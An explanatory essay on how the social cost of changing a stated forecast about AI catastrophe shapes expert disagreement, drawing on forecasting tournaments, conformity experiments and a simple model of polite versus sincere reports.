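# Exchange formats that lower the social cost of changing one's mind about AI risk

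## What an expert risks by changing a forecast on AI

People who think about the dangers of artificial intelligence often state their views as probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the two ends of the range. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, while the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero. When people who disagree this much exchange arguments, they mostly keep their original estimates. One proposed reason is that a person who has stated a view may lose something socially by changing it. An exchange format is the set of rules under which people who disagree share forecasts and reasons, covering who sees what, under which name, and in what order. A different format might reduce that social loss.

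### The numbers and the people who give them

A probability forecast of AI catastrophe attaches a percentage to a defined event by a fixed date. People in the field often call it "P(doom)", but the number depends heavily on how "doom" is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000, according to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a 2023 follow-up study that used "existential catastrophe". This covered extinction and also a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. One person can therefore give a different probability for each definition without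 contradicting themselves. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave 12% to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% to extinction.

The median superforecaster in the same tournament gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Anyone can check such a record on short-range questions, because about one in five of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions with a horizon of two years or less, and nobody knows how far toward 2100 that skill extends.

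"AI expert" is a looser label, covering people with different colleagues to answer to. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's participants, about 170 in all, as half superforecasters and half subject specialists, with the specialists typically coming from academic departments, research labs and think tanks. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and who worried about AI more than most of them, wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Field's survey drew mostly on people who had written machine-learning papers, and only 9% of its 111 respondents worked on AI safety.

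A discussion between experts and superforecasters ought to produce better estimates than either group alone, because experts know the subject and superforecasters know how to turn knowledge into numbers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave a more modest reason for bringing them together in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that policy debates already assume these risks are large enough to matter, but hardly anyone states a starting figure, and a published set of forecasts gives people something to disagree with.

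### Four things to lose

Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence, argument or the views of others. Other people see only a person's reported forecast, which can differ from their private belief. The social cost of updating is what someone expects to lose in standing, belonging or self-respect by changing a stated view. This cost has four parts, which usually occur together.

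The most familiar risk is losing standing with one's own camp. Field describes an online debate that has become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults, and found that opinions cluster. Respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to believe that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so opinions may cluster differently in the profession at large. If a safety researcher lowers a forecast from 25% to 2%, colleagues may see it as joining the other side. Some participants in the 2023 study were in a similar position. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the members of the study's "concerned" group, partly for their ability to present the concerned view clearly.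 This recruitment suggests that members would have found it awkward to abandon that view partway through, though the published report gives participants aliases, which must have eased some of the pressure.

Experts who revise a forecast before a wider audience risk their reputation for competence and consistency. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI outwits world leaders and destroys humanity. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches top human experts) then slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project replied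 with a list of his recorded medians back to 2018 and objected that several newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with a new median, which is a different statistic. The list shows that his median had moved much further, from roughly 2070 to 2030, between 2018 and late 2020, years before the scenario drew press attention. The harm to an expert's reputation seems to depend more on who is watching than on the size of the revision.

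A forecaster also can't count on events to repair the damage. The experts' median forecast gave the world a 97% chance of surviving to 2100, and the superforecasters' gave it 99.6%, so survival would favor the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk by a factor of only about 1.03. Alexander likewise argues that survival would hardly show which group had been right. Without a result to check forecasts against, onlookers have little to judge a forecaster by except how they argue and whether their forecast changes. Changing a forecast should do less damage to superforecasters in this respect, since Big Think's summary of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research attributes their accuracy partly to their willingness to revise.

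Self-image can discourage an expert from changing a forecast even when nobody else is watching. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers of the past three decades, recalls reading a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. He followed the argument but continued to feel good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way". He changed his mind in the winter and spring of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. He writes that accepting the conclusion meant questioning the value of that work and his own sense of value. He told TIME that it was like hearing, after a life of doing good, that you had been building a bomb. A researcher who has spent a career trying to prevent an AI disaster would presumably face a similar reckoning if the disaster came to look unlikely.

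An expert who changes a forecast may also feel that they have lost to a rival. When Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast dates, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced the news with "It's official" in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and reminded readers that he had called the report a work of fiction when it came out. The revision would have embarrassed Kokotajlo a little in any case, but Marcus also made it a victory for a critic. Conceding to a person may be harder than conceding to a machine. In the debates that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports, participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further toward that opponent's position than those who believed it was human, with odds of greater agreement about 37% higher (the confidence interval runs from 3% to 83%). But this is a correlation, and people who found themselves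 agreeing may have concluded that they were talking to a machine. The debaters also weren't experts with a known position to defend.

### Five formats and the costs they address

The simplest remedy is to anonymize rationales, the written reasons behind a probability. Participants read one another's rationales without names or camp labels. The older Delphi method is similar: a group gives anonymous estimates over several rounds and sees a summary of its answers between rounds. If nobody knows who changed a forecast, neither that person's camp nor the public can hold the change against them. Anonymity doesn't protect self-image, however, because people still know what they used to think.

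Self-affirmation addresses self-image directly. Before seeing threatening information, a person spends a few minutes writing about a part of life they value, such as family or friendship. Recalling other grounds for self-respect is meant to make it easier to hear that their work, or their best-known opinion, was a mistake.

In an ideological Turing test, participants try to state the opposing view so well that judges believe they hold it. Success counts as skill, so participants can work through a rival's best arguments without conceding to the rival. They can also voice those arguments in front of their own camp, because everyone understands that it is an exercise.

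A crux is a claim or future event that would change a person's view on the main question if it were settled. A double crux is a crux that two people share, and the term also names the method of conversation they use to look for one. Once they find one, they can investigate it together, so if one of them later changes their mind, they are yielding to a fact rather than to the other person. If they also write down beforehand what would change their minds, anyone who later updates is doing what they said they would do, which protects their reputation for consistency.

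Face-saving revision means changing a public forecast in a way that preserves the forecaster's reputation for competence and consistency, for instance by keeping a dated log of every estimate or announcing in advance that revisions will come. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

### The pull toward agreement

Social pressure can also make people change their forecasts when they have no reason to. The organizers of the 2023 study looked for collaborative participants, and moderators stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant joined a video call with a member of the other group, where the two summarized each other's views. After eight weeks of this, a skeptic who still privately believes the risk is 0.1% might report 1% to be polite.

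In the social psychologist Herbert Kelman's terms, our skeptic has complied, which means agreeing outwardly because others are watching, and has not internalized the view, which means accepting it as one's own. The social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished normative influence, where a person moves toward others to be accepted by them, from informational influence, where a person moves because the others' view is itself evidence. If the skeptic thinks "these people have studied this for years and they're worried, so I have probably missed something", the influence is informational, and the new number is likely to be sincere.

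In practice, the two kinds of influence are hard to separate. In mid-2024 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, moved his median date for AGI from 2038 to 2035, and attributed this partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He may have been persuaded by their reasons, or he may have moved toward their view because he was among them. Rosenberg and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They found that, for each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. They thought informational influence was the more likely explanation, but left the question to future work.

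People can even plan to act on one estimate while believing another. Alexander, who had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, asked himself after the 2022 tournament whether he ought to defer to its much lower figures. He considered acting on the expert view while keeping his own estimate, but eventually reported 20 to 25%, the lowest he could honestly get himself to feel. It is also hard to tell whether scholars in other fields have changed their minds. When asked whether a joint project with an opponent had shifted anyone's beliefs, about 34% of respondents in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". One said that "perhaps both sides moved a little more towards a middle ground", which could be a description of a real change of mind or a courtesy to a former opponent.

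This complicates the case for anonymity. Hiding a skeptic's name removes the pressure to stay loyal to other skeptics, which discourages changing a forecast, but also the pressure to be polite to everyone else, which encourages it. Forecasts may therefore move more or less than in an open discussion, depending on which pressure was stronger.

### Different weights on the same evidence

Experts may not want to change their forecasts even if doing so carried little social risk. In the 2023 study, the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Karger noted in the podcast interview that people's forecasts for different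 kinds of risk were correlated in the 2022 tournament, as one would expect if they rested on a general sense of how fragile the world is.

Two people like this can both reason correctly and still disagree widely. The two groups began with median forecasts of 0.1% and 25%. Suppose a skeptic and a concerned participant with those forecasts see evidence that they agree is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each doubles their odds. The skeptic goes from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned participant from 25% to 40%, which widens the gap in percentage points. If the evidence is a theoretical argument, the skeptic may not accept that it justifies even doubling the odds.

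A less flattering version of this account also leaves out the social cost of changing one's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have searched more freely for evidence confirming their existing views as the risk of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded. On that reading, the problem with forecasts for 2100 is that forecasters risk too little by being wrong.

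Bengio's story can support either explanation. He suspects that his self-image delayed him for years, but he had known the argument since about 2019, and the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 finally changed his mind. Social cost is a less natural explanation for the superforecasters, because their work rewards revision and they barely changed their forecasts either, though they too may dislike conceding to a rival. If people disagree only because they weigh the evidence differently, a skeptic given complete anonymity and a graceful way to revise would report the same number as before.

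## How to tell a changed belief from a polite answer

Suppose a participant in a study on AI risk starts with a forecast of 25%, spends some weeks talking to a skeptic whose forecast is 1%, and finishes at 20%. The organizers can't tell from the new forecast alone whether this person has become less worried, because people with quite different beliefs can report the same 20%.

### A simple model of a reported forecast

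The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real forecasters. A person privately believes that the probability is b. Their earlier public forecast was p, and their discussion partner's forecast is q. They report the number r that makes this sum as small as possible:

(r − b)² + λ(r − p)² + μ(r − q)²

The first term stands for the discomfort of saying something one doesn't believe. The weight λ is how much it costs the person to depart from their earlier forecast, and μ is how awkward they find it to stay far from their partner. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

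r = (b + λp + μq) / (1 + λ + μ)

The report is therefore a weighted average of the person's belief, their old forecast and their partner's forecast.

Suppose two concerned participants, Ruth and Tom, both start at 25% and talk to a skeptic at 1%. The skeptic convinces Ruth to lower her belief to 15%. She is embarrassed to change her public position (λ = 1) but feels no need to please the skeptic (μ = 0), so she reports (15 + 25) / 2 = 20%. Tom still believes 25%. He is as attached to his old forecast as Ruth is to hers (λ = 1), but he likes the skeptic and doesn't want to seem stubborn (μ = 0.5), so he reports (25 + 25 + 0.5) / 2.5, also about 20%. Their reports match, even though Ruth's belief fell by twice as much as she admits and Tom's didn't change. If the organizers could ask them in complete privacy, so that λ and μ both fell to zero, Ruth would say 15% and Tom 25%.

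Loyalty and politeness can also cancel each other out. Someone whose belief fell to 15%, with λ = 1.4 and μ = 1, reports exactly 15% even though both pressures distort the answer.

Politeness has a much larger relative effect on small forecasts. In the model, a skeptic who believes 0.1%, with a slight wish to be agreeable (μ = 0.05) and no attachment to the old number, reports 1.3% when paired with someone at 25%. That is thirteen times the original forecast. A concerned participant at 25% who is just as agreeable toward a partner at 0.1% reports 23.8%. Both have moved by 1.2 percentage points, but anyone who measures movement in ratios will think the skeptic's belief has changed dramatically. This result comes partly from the model's use of percentage points to measure distance. A forecaster who thinks in odds would see a thirteenfold increase as a large concession and would be less willing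 to make it just to be agreeable.

The weight μ covers only normative influence. Informational influence moves b itself, and then the person really has updated.

### Asking again in private

The most direct test is to ask the person for their forecast again where neither their partner nor their own camp can see the answer. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) shows both the value of this test and its main weakness. In the experiment, 101 psychology students at New York University judged which of three lines matched a given line in length. The right answer was easy to see, but on most rounds the other people in the experiment all gave the same wrong one. Each student had 24 chances to copy the error.

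In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, some students judged lines aloud in a room with three of the experimenters' accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and watched lights that supposedly showed three other students' answers. Students in the open room made an average of 7.08 errors by following the others, compared with 5.92 for those behind partitions, so privacy removed only about a sixth of the errors. Earlier students who judged the lines alone had made fewer than one error each, which means the students behind partitions were still following the others quite often. Deutsch and Gerard took this as a sign of informational influence, since agreement among several people is usually good evidence.

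But questionnaires afterwards showed that many of the students behind partitions hadn't realized that nobody could identify their answers. For them the partition only hid the other students' facial reactions. Some of the 5.92 errors were probably still politeness, so the true effect of privacy was probably larger. Organizers of a study with AI experts would have a harder time convincing participants that their answers are private, because the participants may know one another's opinions and prose style, and the organizers can usually see who gave which number. If participants don't believe the promise of privacy, λ and μ stay roughly the same.

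Privacy also did not stop students from conforming when they felt they belonged to a team. Deutsch and Gerard told one set of students, again behind partitions, that they were competing with other groups and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of theater tickets. These students made 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as students who worked behind partitions without a team. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, without being asked, that they felt obligated to the other members. Their teammates were strangers behind other partitions, the team had just formed, and an accomplice had made up the answers they saw from the others. Participants who have spent two months on a joint project about AI risk might well feel a stronger obligation.

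Writing an answer down before seeing anyone else's had a bigger effect than privacy. Students behind partitions made 1.38 errors when they signed their initial answers and handed them in, and 1.37 when they wrote them on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with unsigned sheets still felt somebody might look. So they gave another eleven students a Magic Pad, a toy on which writing disappears when the user lifts a plastic cover, and made it clear that nobody else would ever know what they had written. These students made 3.90 errors, compared with 5.92 for students who wrote nothing, so the wish to be consistent with oneself reduced errors even without an audience.

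This is a problem for private re-elicitation, because part of λ remains even when nobody else sees the answer. If half of Ruth's reluctance concerns her own self-image, she privately reports (15 + 0.5 × 25) / 1.5, or about 18%, and the organizers still underestimate how far she has moved. It also means that an early written forecast can hurt as well as help. Commitment protected the students from a mistake because their first judgments were nearly always right. But nobody knows whether an expert's first forecast for 2100 is right, and a commitment that helps the expert avoid agreeing out of politeness may also help them resist a good argument.

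AI experts have careers and colleagues at stake, unlike the students, who judged lines among strangers. In one respect, though, the experiment may understate the pressure on forecasters, since hardly anyone can be as sure about AI in 2100 as about a line they saw three seconds ago. The students followed the others slightly more often when they judged the lines from memory (2.60 errors per series, against 2.20 with the lines in view), presumably because they were less sure of themselves.

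### Public and private opinions

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, ran a larger experiment on opinions, which are closer to forecasts than judgments of line length are. He asked 1,699 students at two Californian universities how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as reparations for slavery and Confederate statues. He promised some students complete anonymity and told the others that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers. At one university, the students in this second group then saw their first and last names on the screen.

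The public answers were closer to the view that students considered socially acceptable, but only by about 0.13 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.07. On the original scale, answering publicly moved the average answer to each statement by between a tenth and a third of a point. It made almost no difference on dull subjects such as import tariffs. In an earlier draft, which used only students from Santa Barbara, Braghieri had estimated the shift at 0.24 standard deviations, so the estimate shrank as the sample grew.

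Although the shift was small, the public answers carried 30 to 50% less information about the students than the private ones, according to Orlando's summary in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*. This is mostly because people shade their answers by different amounts. If everyone shaded them by the same known amount, a listener could undo it. In the model above, anyone who knows that λ = 1 and μ = 0 can recover Ruth's belief by doubling her 20% and subtracting her old 25%. Braghieri proves a version of this for his own model. He also proves that the method fails when some people care more about their image than others, because the listener can't tell a sincere moderate from a conformist. In his study, independents and Republicans shaded their answers more than Democrats did. The organizers of a study on AI risk therefore can't correct for politeness by applying a standard discount to everyone's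 movement, since any such discount would be wrong for at least one of Ruth and Tom.

The campus results apply only partly to AI experts. An expert with a published record risks more than a student answering a survey, so experts might adjust their answers more to suit their audience. But the acceptable answer is fairly obvious on a liberal campus, while an AI expert in a mixed group faces two audiences that approve of opposite answers, and those pressures may partly offset each other.

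Experts may also misstate a forecast for honorable reasons. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analyzed an adviser who has the same goals as the decision maker but might look biased. Such an adviser may misstate what they know so that they are believed later, and if they care enough about this, their advice conveys no information. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 25% might tell officials 10% so that they take the next warning seriously. That researcher will repeat the 10% figure in any setting the officials might hear about.

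### Asking again later

Polite answers should also fade with time. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished identification from compliance and internalization. In identification, a person adopts a view because it goes with a relationship they value. They aren't pretending, but they haven't accepted the view on its merits. Kelman wanted to specify when such a change stays superficial and when it lasts, and he first tested the framework in experiments on persuasive messages, as he recalls in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006).

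When a person will repeat a new forecast depends on which of his three processes produced it. A person who has complied will give it only while the people they want to please can see the answer. Someone who has identified with a discussion partner may repeat it in private, as long as the partner is on their mind. Only a person who has internalized the view should still give it in private weeks later, when nothing reminds them of the study. To tell the three apart, researchers have to ask at least three times: in front of the partner, privately straight afterwards, and privately after a delay. Researchers who skip the last step could easily mistake a friendship formed over eight weeks of video calls for a change of mind about AI.

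A delayed forecast can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose Ruth goes back to colleagues who all worry about AI as much as she used to, and λ rises from 1 to 3. If she thinks they might hear her answer, she now reports (15 + 3 × 25) / 4 = 22.5%. She still believes 15% and has shifted her answer toward her colleagues' view, but it looks as if her politeness toward the skeptic has worn off. Everyone's forecast may also move for reasons unconnected with the study, such as AI companies releasing several new systems over a few months, so the organizers need forecasts on the same dates from people who didn't take part in the exchange.

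### Paying people to be right

Paying forecasters for accuracy can make it more expensive for them to report something they don't believe. A common method is a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes b and reports r should expect to lose (r − b)² times the stake, compared with an honest report. This loss has the same form as the first term of the model, so payment gives honesty more weight. If the organizers could make honesty nine times as important as before, Ruth would report 16% and Tom about 24%, and the difference between them would be easy to see.

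Small payments are sometimes enough to get people to say what they believe. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) cites work by Bullock and colleagues in which bonuses of roughly 25 cents halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Apparently, many of them had been showing support for their party rather than saying what they thought. But the researchers could check those answers immediately.

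The same method is almost useless for an outcome in 2100, because the expected loss from misreporting a belief is too small to make an awkward conversation worth risking. With a stake of $1,000, Tom loses 0.05² × $1,000, or $2.50, in expectation by reporting 20% when he believes 25%. If the organizers pay out in 2100 and he discounts the future at 3% a year, that loss is worth about 28 cents to him in 2026, assuming he expects to be alive to collect the payout. The skeptic who politely raises 0.1% to 1% loses about eight cents even before discounting.

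Paying forecasters based on whether humanity goes extinct would reward low forecasts rather than honest ones, because nobody could pay or collect after an extinction. A forecaster who can be paid only if humanity survives does best by reporting a zero chance of extinction, whatever they believe.

Organizers can instead pay for forecasts about the next year or two. If Ruth says she changed her forecast because she now expects slower progress in AI, she should be willing to bet on a question about that progress that will soon have an answer. This tests only her near-term predictions, and she might have changed her mind about something else, such as how easily people could control a very capable system. Whom the organizers pay also matters. Deutsch and Gerard awarded their theater tickets for accuracy, but because the prize went to groups, the students conformed more and got more answers wrong.

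Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait for outcomes by paying people for predicting other people's forecasts. Organizers might reward participants for coming close to the median forecast of a separate group of good forecasters. They can pay within days, and the reward doesn't depend on anyone surviving to 2100. Participants therefore have a reason to work hard on a distant question and to understand how people outside their own camp think. A person who puts showing loyalty ahead of being accurate earns less.

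The method can't make the other group honest, though. If its members believe 25% but report 20% to keep good relations, predicting 20% earns the money. A whole community could settle on a figure that no member privately believes, and each participant would profit from predicting it. A forecaster who notices something everyone else missed also has an incentive to withhold it, because using it would only move their forecast away from the median. And Tom could get better at predicting the skeptics' forecasts without coming to agree with them.

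Organizers could also pay participants to predict what others would say in private. In the earlier draft, Braghieri showed students the public answers and paid them for accurately predicting the average private answers. The students understood the average distortion fairly well, but most didn't realize that political affiliation was the main difference between those who shaded their answers a lot and those who shaded them little. Such predictions might therefore help estimate how polite a group's answers are overall, but they would be a poor guide to whether Ruth or Tom was the polite one.

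### Other things that should change with the belief

Someone who revises a belief about AI catastrophe only to be agreeable may forget to adjust the beliefs connected to it. Suppose Tom has said there is an 80% chance that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything by 2070, and has put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't. These figures imply an overall chance of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If he now reports 20% overall but repeats the other three numbers, he hasn't adjusted his other beliefs to match. Organizers can run the same check on forecasts conditional on a crux.

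Inconsistent forecasts alone don't prove that someone was just being polite. Many people's forecasts don't add up before the discussion either, so researchers need the full set of numbers from before and after it. Ruth might have sincerely moved to 15% because of one good argument without having worked out which component it affects. Tom, if he is good at arithmetic, could lower all the components to match a polite answer. The check works better when the organizers ask the related questions on another day and don't remind participants of their earlier answers.

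Behavior is harder to fake because it usually requires people to give something up. Braghieri gave his students a chance to support a charity and later emailed those at Santa Barbara an invitation to sign a petition for compulsory training on sexual harassment. In the earlier draft, he reports that students' private answers predicted their background, and their behavior in decisions with something at stake, more accurately than their public answers did. This is a good reason to treat the private answers as more sincere, and not just as a different performance for the researcher.

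Researchers could likewise look at where AI experts later give money, which projects they take on, or which figure they use with their own colleagues. But few of these decisions depend on whether the risk is 15% or 25%. Ruth would probably keep working on AI safety at either figure, and a funder who thought the risk had fallen from 25% to 15% would have little reason to cancel a grant. A shift from 25% to 0.1% ought to change how someone behaves, but the shifts in these studies are typically small, and unchanged behavior is then weak evidence about whether a belief changed. Behavior that colleagues can see is also subject to the same pressures as a public forecast.

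### Pleasing the researcher

All of these tests are still open to demand effects, where participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. Anyone who joins a study called a "persuasion tournament" or spends weeks in moderated discussion can guess that the organizers would find changes of mind interesting. A private questionnaire doesn't solve this, because it hides answers from the partner but not from the researcher.

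Mummolo and Peterson tested how much such guesses matter in surveys. They repeated five well-known types of political science experiment with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset the hypothesis. In an experiment on the choice of news articles, for example, they told some respondents that they expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and told others that they expected the reverse. On average, the experiments' effects did not detectably differ between respondents who knew the hypothesis and those who didn't. When the researchers offered 25 cents for answers that would confirm the hypothesis, they saw a difference in some experiments but none when they pooled all of them.

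Economists have come to similar conclusions. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told participants in eleven standard tasks what the researchers expected, reasoning that the true demand effect should lie within the range such messages produce. Mild messages moved answers by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. Strong ones moved them by about 0.6, according to the World Bank's summary of the same work, *More experimenter demand effects*. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people that found no such effects. The latest review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the danger is limited and that good design normally prevents it.

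This reassuring conclusion does not carry over directly to AI experts. About a third of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could pick the right hypothesis from a list without any help. Telling people the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 14 and 19 percentage points in the first two experiments, so many evidently hadn't read the message. A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), concludes from an argument by a researcher named Sood that survey respondents may fail to please researchers because they aren't listening. An expert who spends weeks in a study is listening, and may also know the organizers socially or hope to work with them. Their situation looks more like that of people who received the strong messages than the mild ones.

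These effects are also hard to translate into forecasts. If experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations would be 2.6 points, which is a small change for someone at 25% but a sevenfold increase for someone at 0.4%. So a modest demand effect could account for an apparently dramatic change among skeptics.

Organizers can measure how much the wish to please affects participants' answers by borrowing Mummolo and Peterson's method. They would tell a random half of the participants that they expect the two sides to converge, and the other half that they expect no movement. If both halves move equally, the wish to please probably isn't driving the result. The comparison would be imprecise with only a few dozen experts, but it takes almost no extra effort. Replacing the discussion partner with a language model removes one person whose feelings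 a participant might spare, though the researchers will still read the answers.

Asking participants the same question twice can make them want to look consistent, because they remember their first answer. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that researchers often dismiss this worry based on just six earlier experiments, all with volunteers who were used to answering surveys. One precaution is to ask some randomly chosen participants for a forecast only at the end. They have no earlier answer in the study to defend, although a well-known expert may already have published a forecast.

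A control group helps with most of these problems if its members have an equally pleasant conversation. When one group debates AI risk with a likable opponent and another fills in a form, any difference between them could come from the arguments or from the opponent's company. A better control group would spend the same number of hours talking about something else with an equally friendly person from the other camp. Its members would feel some of the same goodwill and the same awareness of being in a study.

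If the control participants never learn their partner's forecast, they have no number to be polite toward, so this comparison misses Tom's kind of politeness. If they do learn it, they may treat it as evidence and sincerely update, and then subtracting their movement removes some real changes of belief from the result. The cleanest design has both kinds of control group, but a study in this field may struggle to recruit enough experts for even one.

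### A checklist for any study

- Did participants give their final forecast where neither their partner nor their own camp could see it, and did they believe that?
- Did the organizers ask again, in private, at least several weeks later, and compare the answers with those of people outside the exchange?
- Did anyone stand to gain or lose from the accuracy of a forecast, on a question that will have an answer soon enough to matter to them?
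- Did related and conditional forecasts move in step with the main one?
- Did participants later do anything that they would have been unlikely to do at their old forecast?
- Did a control group have an equally friendly conversation, and did its members know the other side's forecast?
- Did the organizers check whether participants guessed the hoped-for result, or tell different participants to expect different results?
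- Does the change still look large in both percentage points and ratios?

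## What happened when AI experts and forecasters argued about risk

In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, had them argue for weeks or months, and compared their forecasts before and after. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants mostly wrote comments to one another. The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work out together how to test or explain their disagreement, and its participants also met on video. Most participants' forecasts changed little in either project. The institute wasn't trying to measure the social cost of changing one's mind, so its evidence on that question is indirect, but it comes from experts and forecasters arguing about AI risk itself.

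### A tournament that paid people to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Not all of the experts worked on AI, and some were graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. Among the AI specialists alone, the median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

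The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022, and participants wrote rationales and revised their forecasts in teams. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts accurately, but these bonuses did not reward participants for changing their own minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, "even among the most active participants". Karger (2023) likewise reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" in *Forecasting existential risks*. If low engagement were the only reason participants failed to converge, the most active ones should have moved noticeably more.

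Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, recalled that the organizers had spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He thought most of the useful persuasion happened in the first couple of weeks of a phase that lasted nearly three months. He also admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI wasn't mostly hype, because he had spent so long among people who already agreed with him. One participant wrote in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another said they had changed their mind in many good conversations but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls.

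Many experts also dropped out: 51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters, according to one reader of the full paper. Quitting is an easy way to avoid conceding a point, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with disagreement or unusually sure of themselves. A more ordinary explanation for the dropouts is the workload, since one participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast.

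Both groups underestimated AI progress on at least one short-range question. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts expected $65 million. Scott Alexander pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 had probably already cost about $60 million.

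On both of these questions, an expert who had deferred to the superforecasters in 2022 would have become less accurate, so a format that makes people converge doesn't necessarily improve their forecasts. Two questions can't settle who is right about 2100, however, and forecasts of slow progress tend to be proven wrong earlier than forecasts of fast progress, because a prediction of rapid change can't be proven wrong until its deadline passes.

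### Eight weeks of closer contact

The 2023 project addressed several of these complaints. From 1 April to 31 May, 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants focused on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were all experts, and the organizers expected them to give estimates above 10%.

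Most of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement. Moderators also ran about 35 one-hour video calls, each between one skeptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

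The organizers also asked the skeptics to do extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series on how AI could transform the world, *Most Important Century*, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. This was a reasonable response to the complaint that the superforecasters in the tournament had never properly met the case for worrying about AI. But it means the project tested whether the concerned group's arguments could persuade skeptics more thoroughly than it tested whether the skeptics' arguments could persuade the concerned group.

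The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between them shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because of the concerned group. Proportionally, however, each median moved by a fifth.

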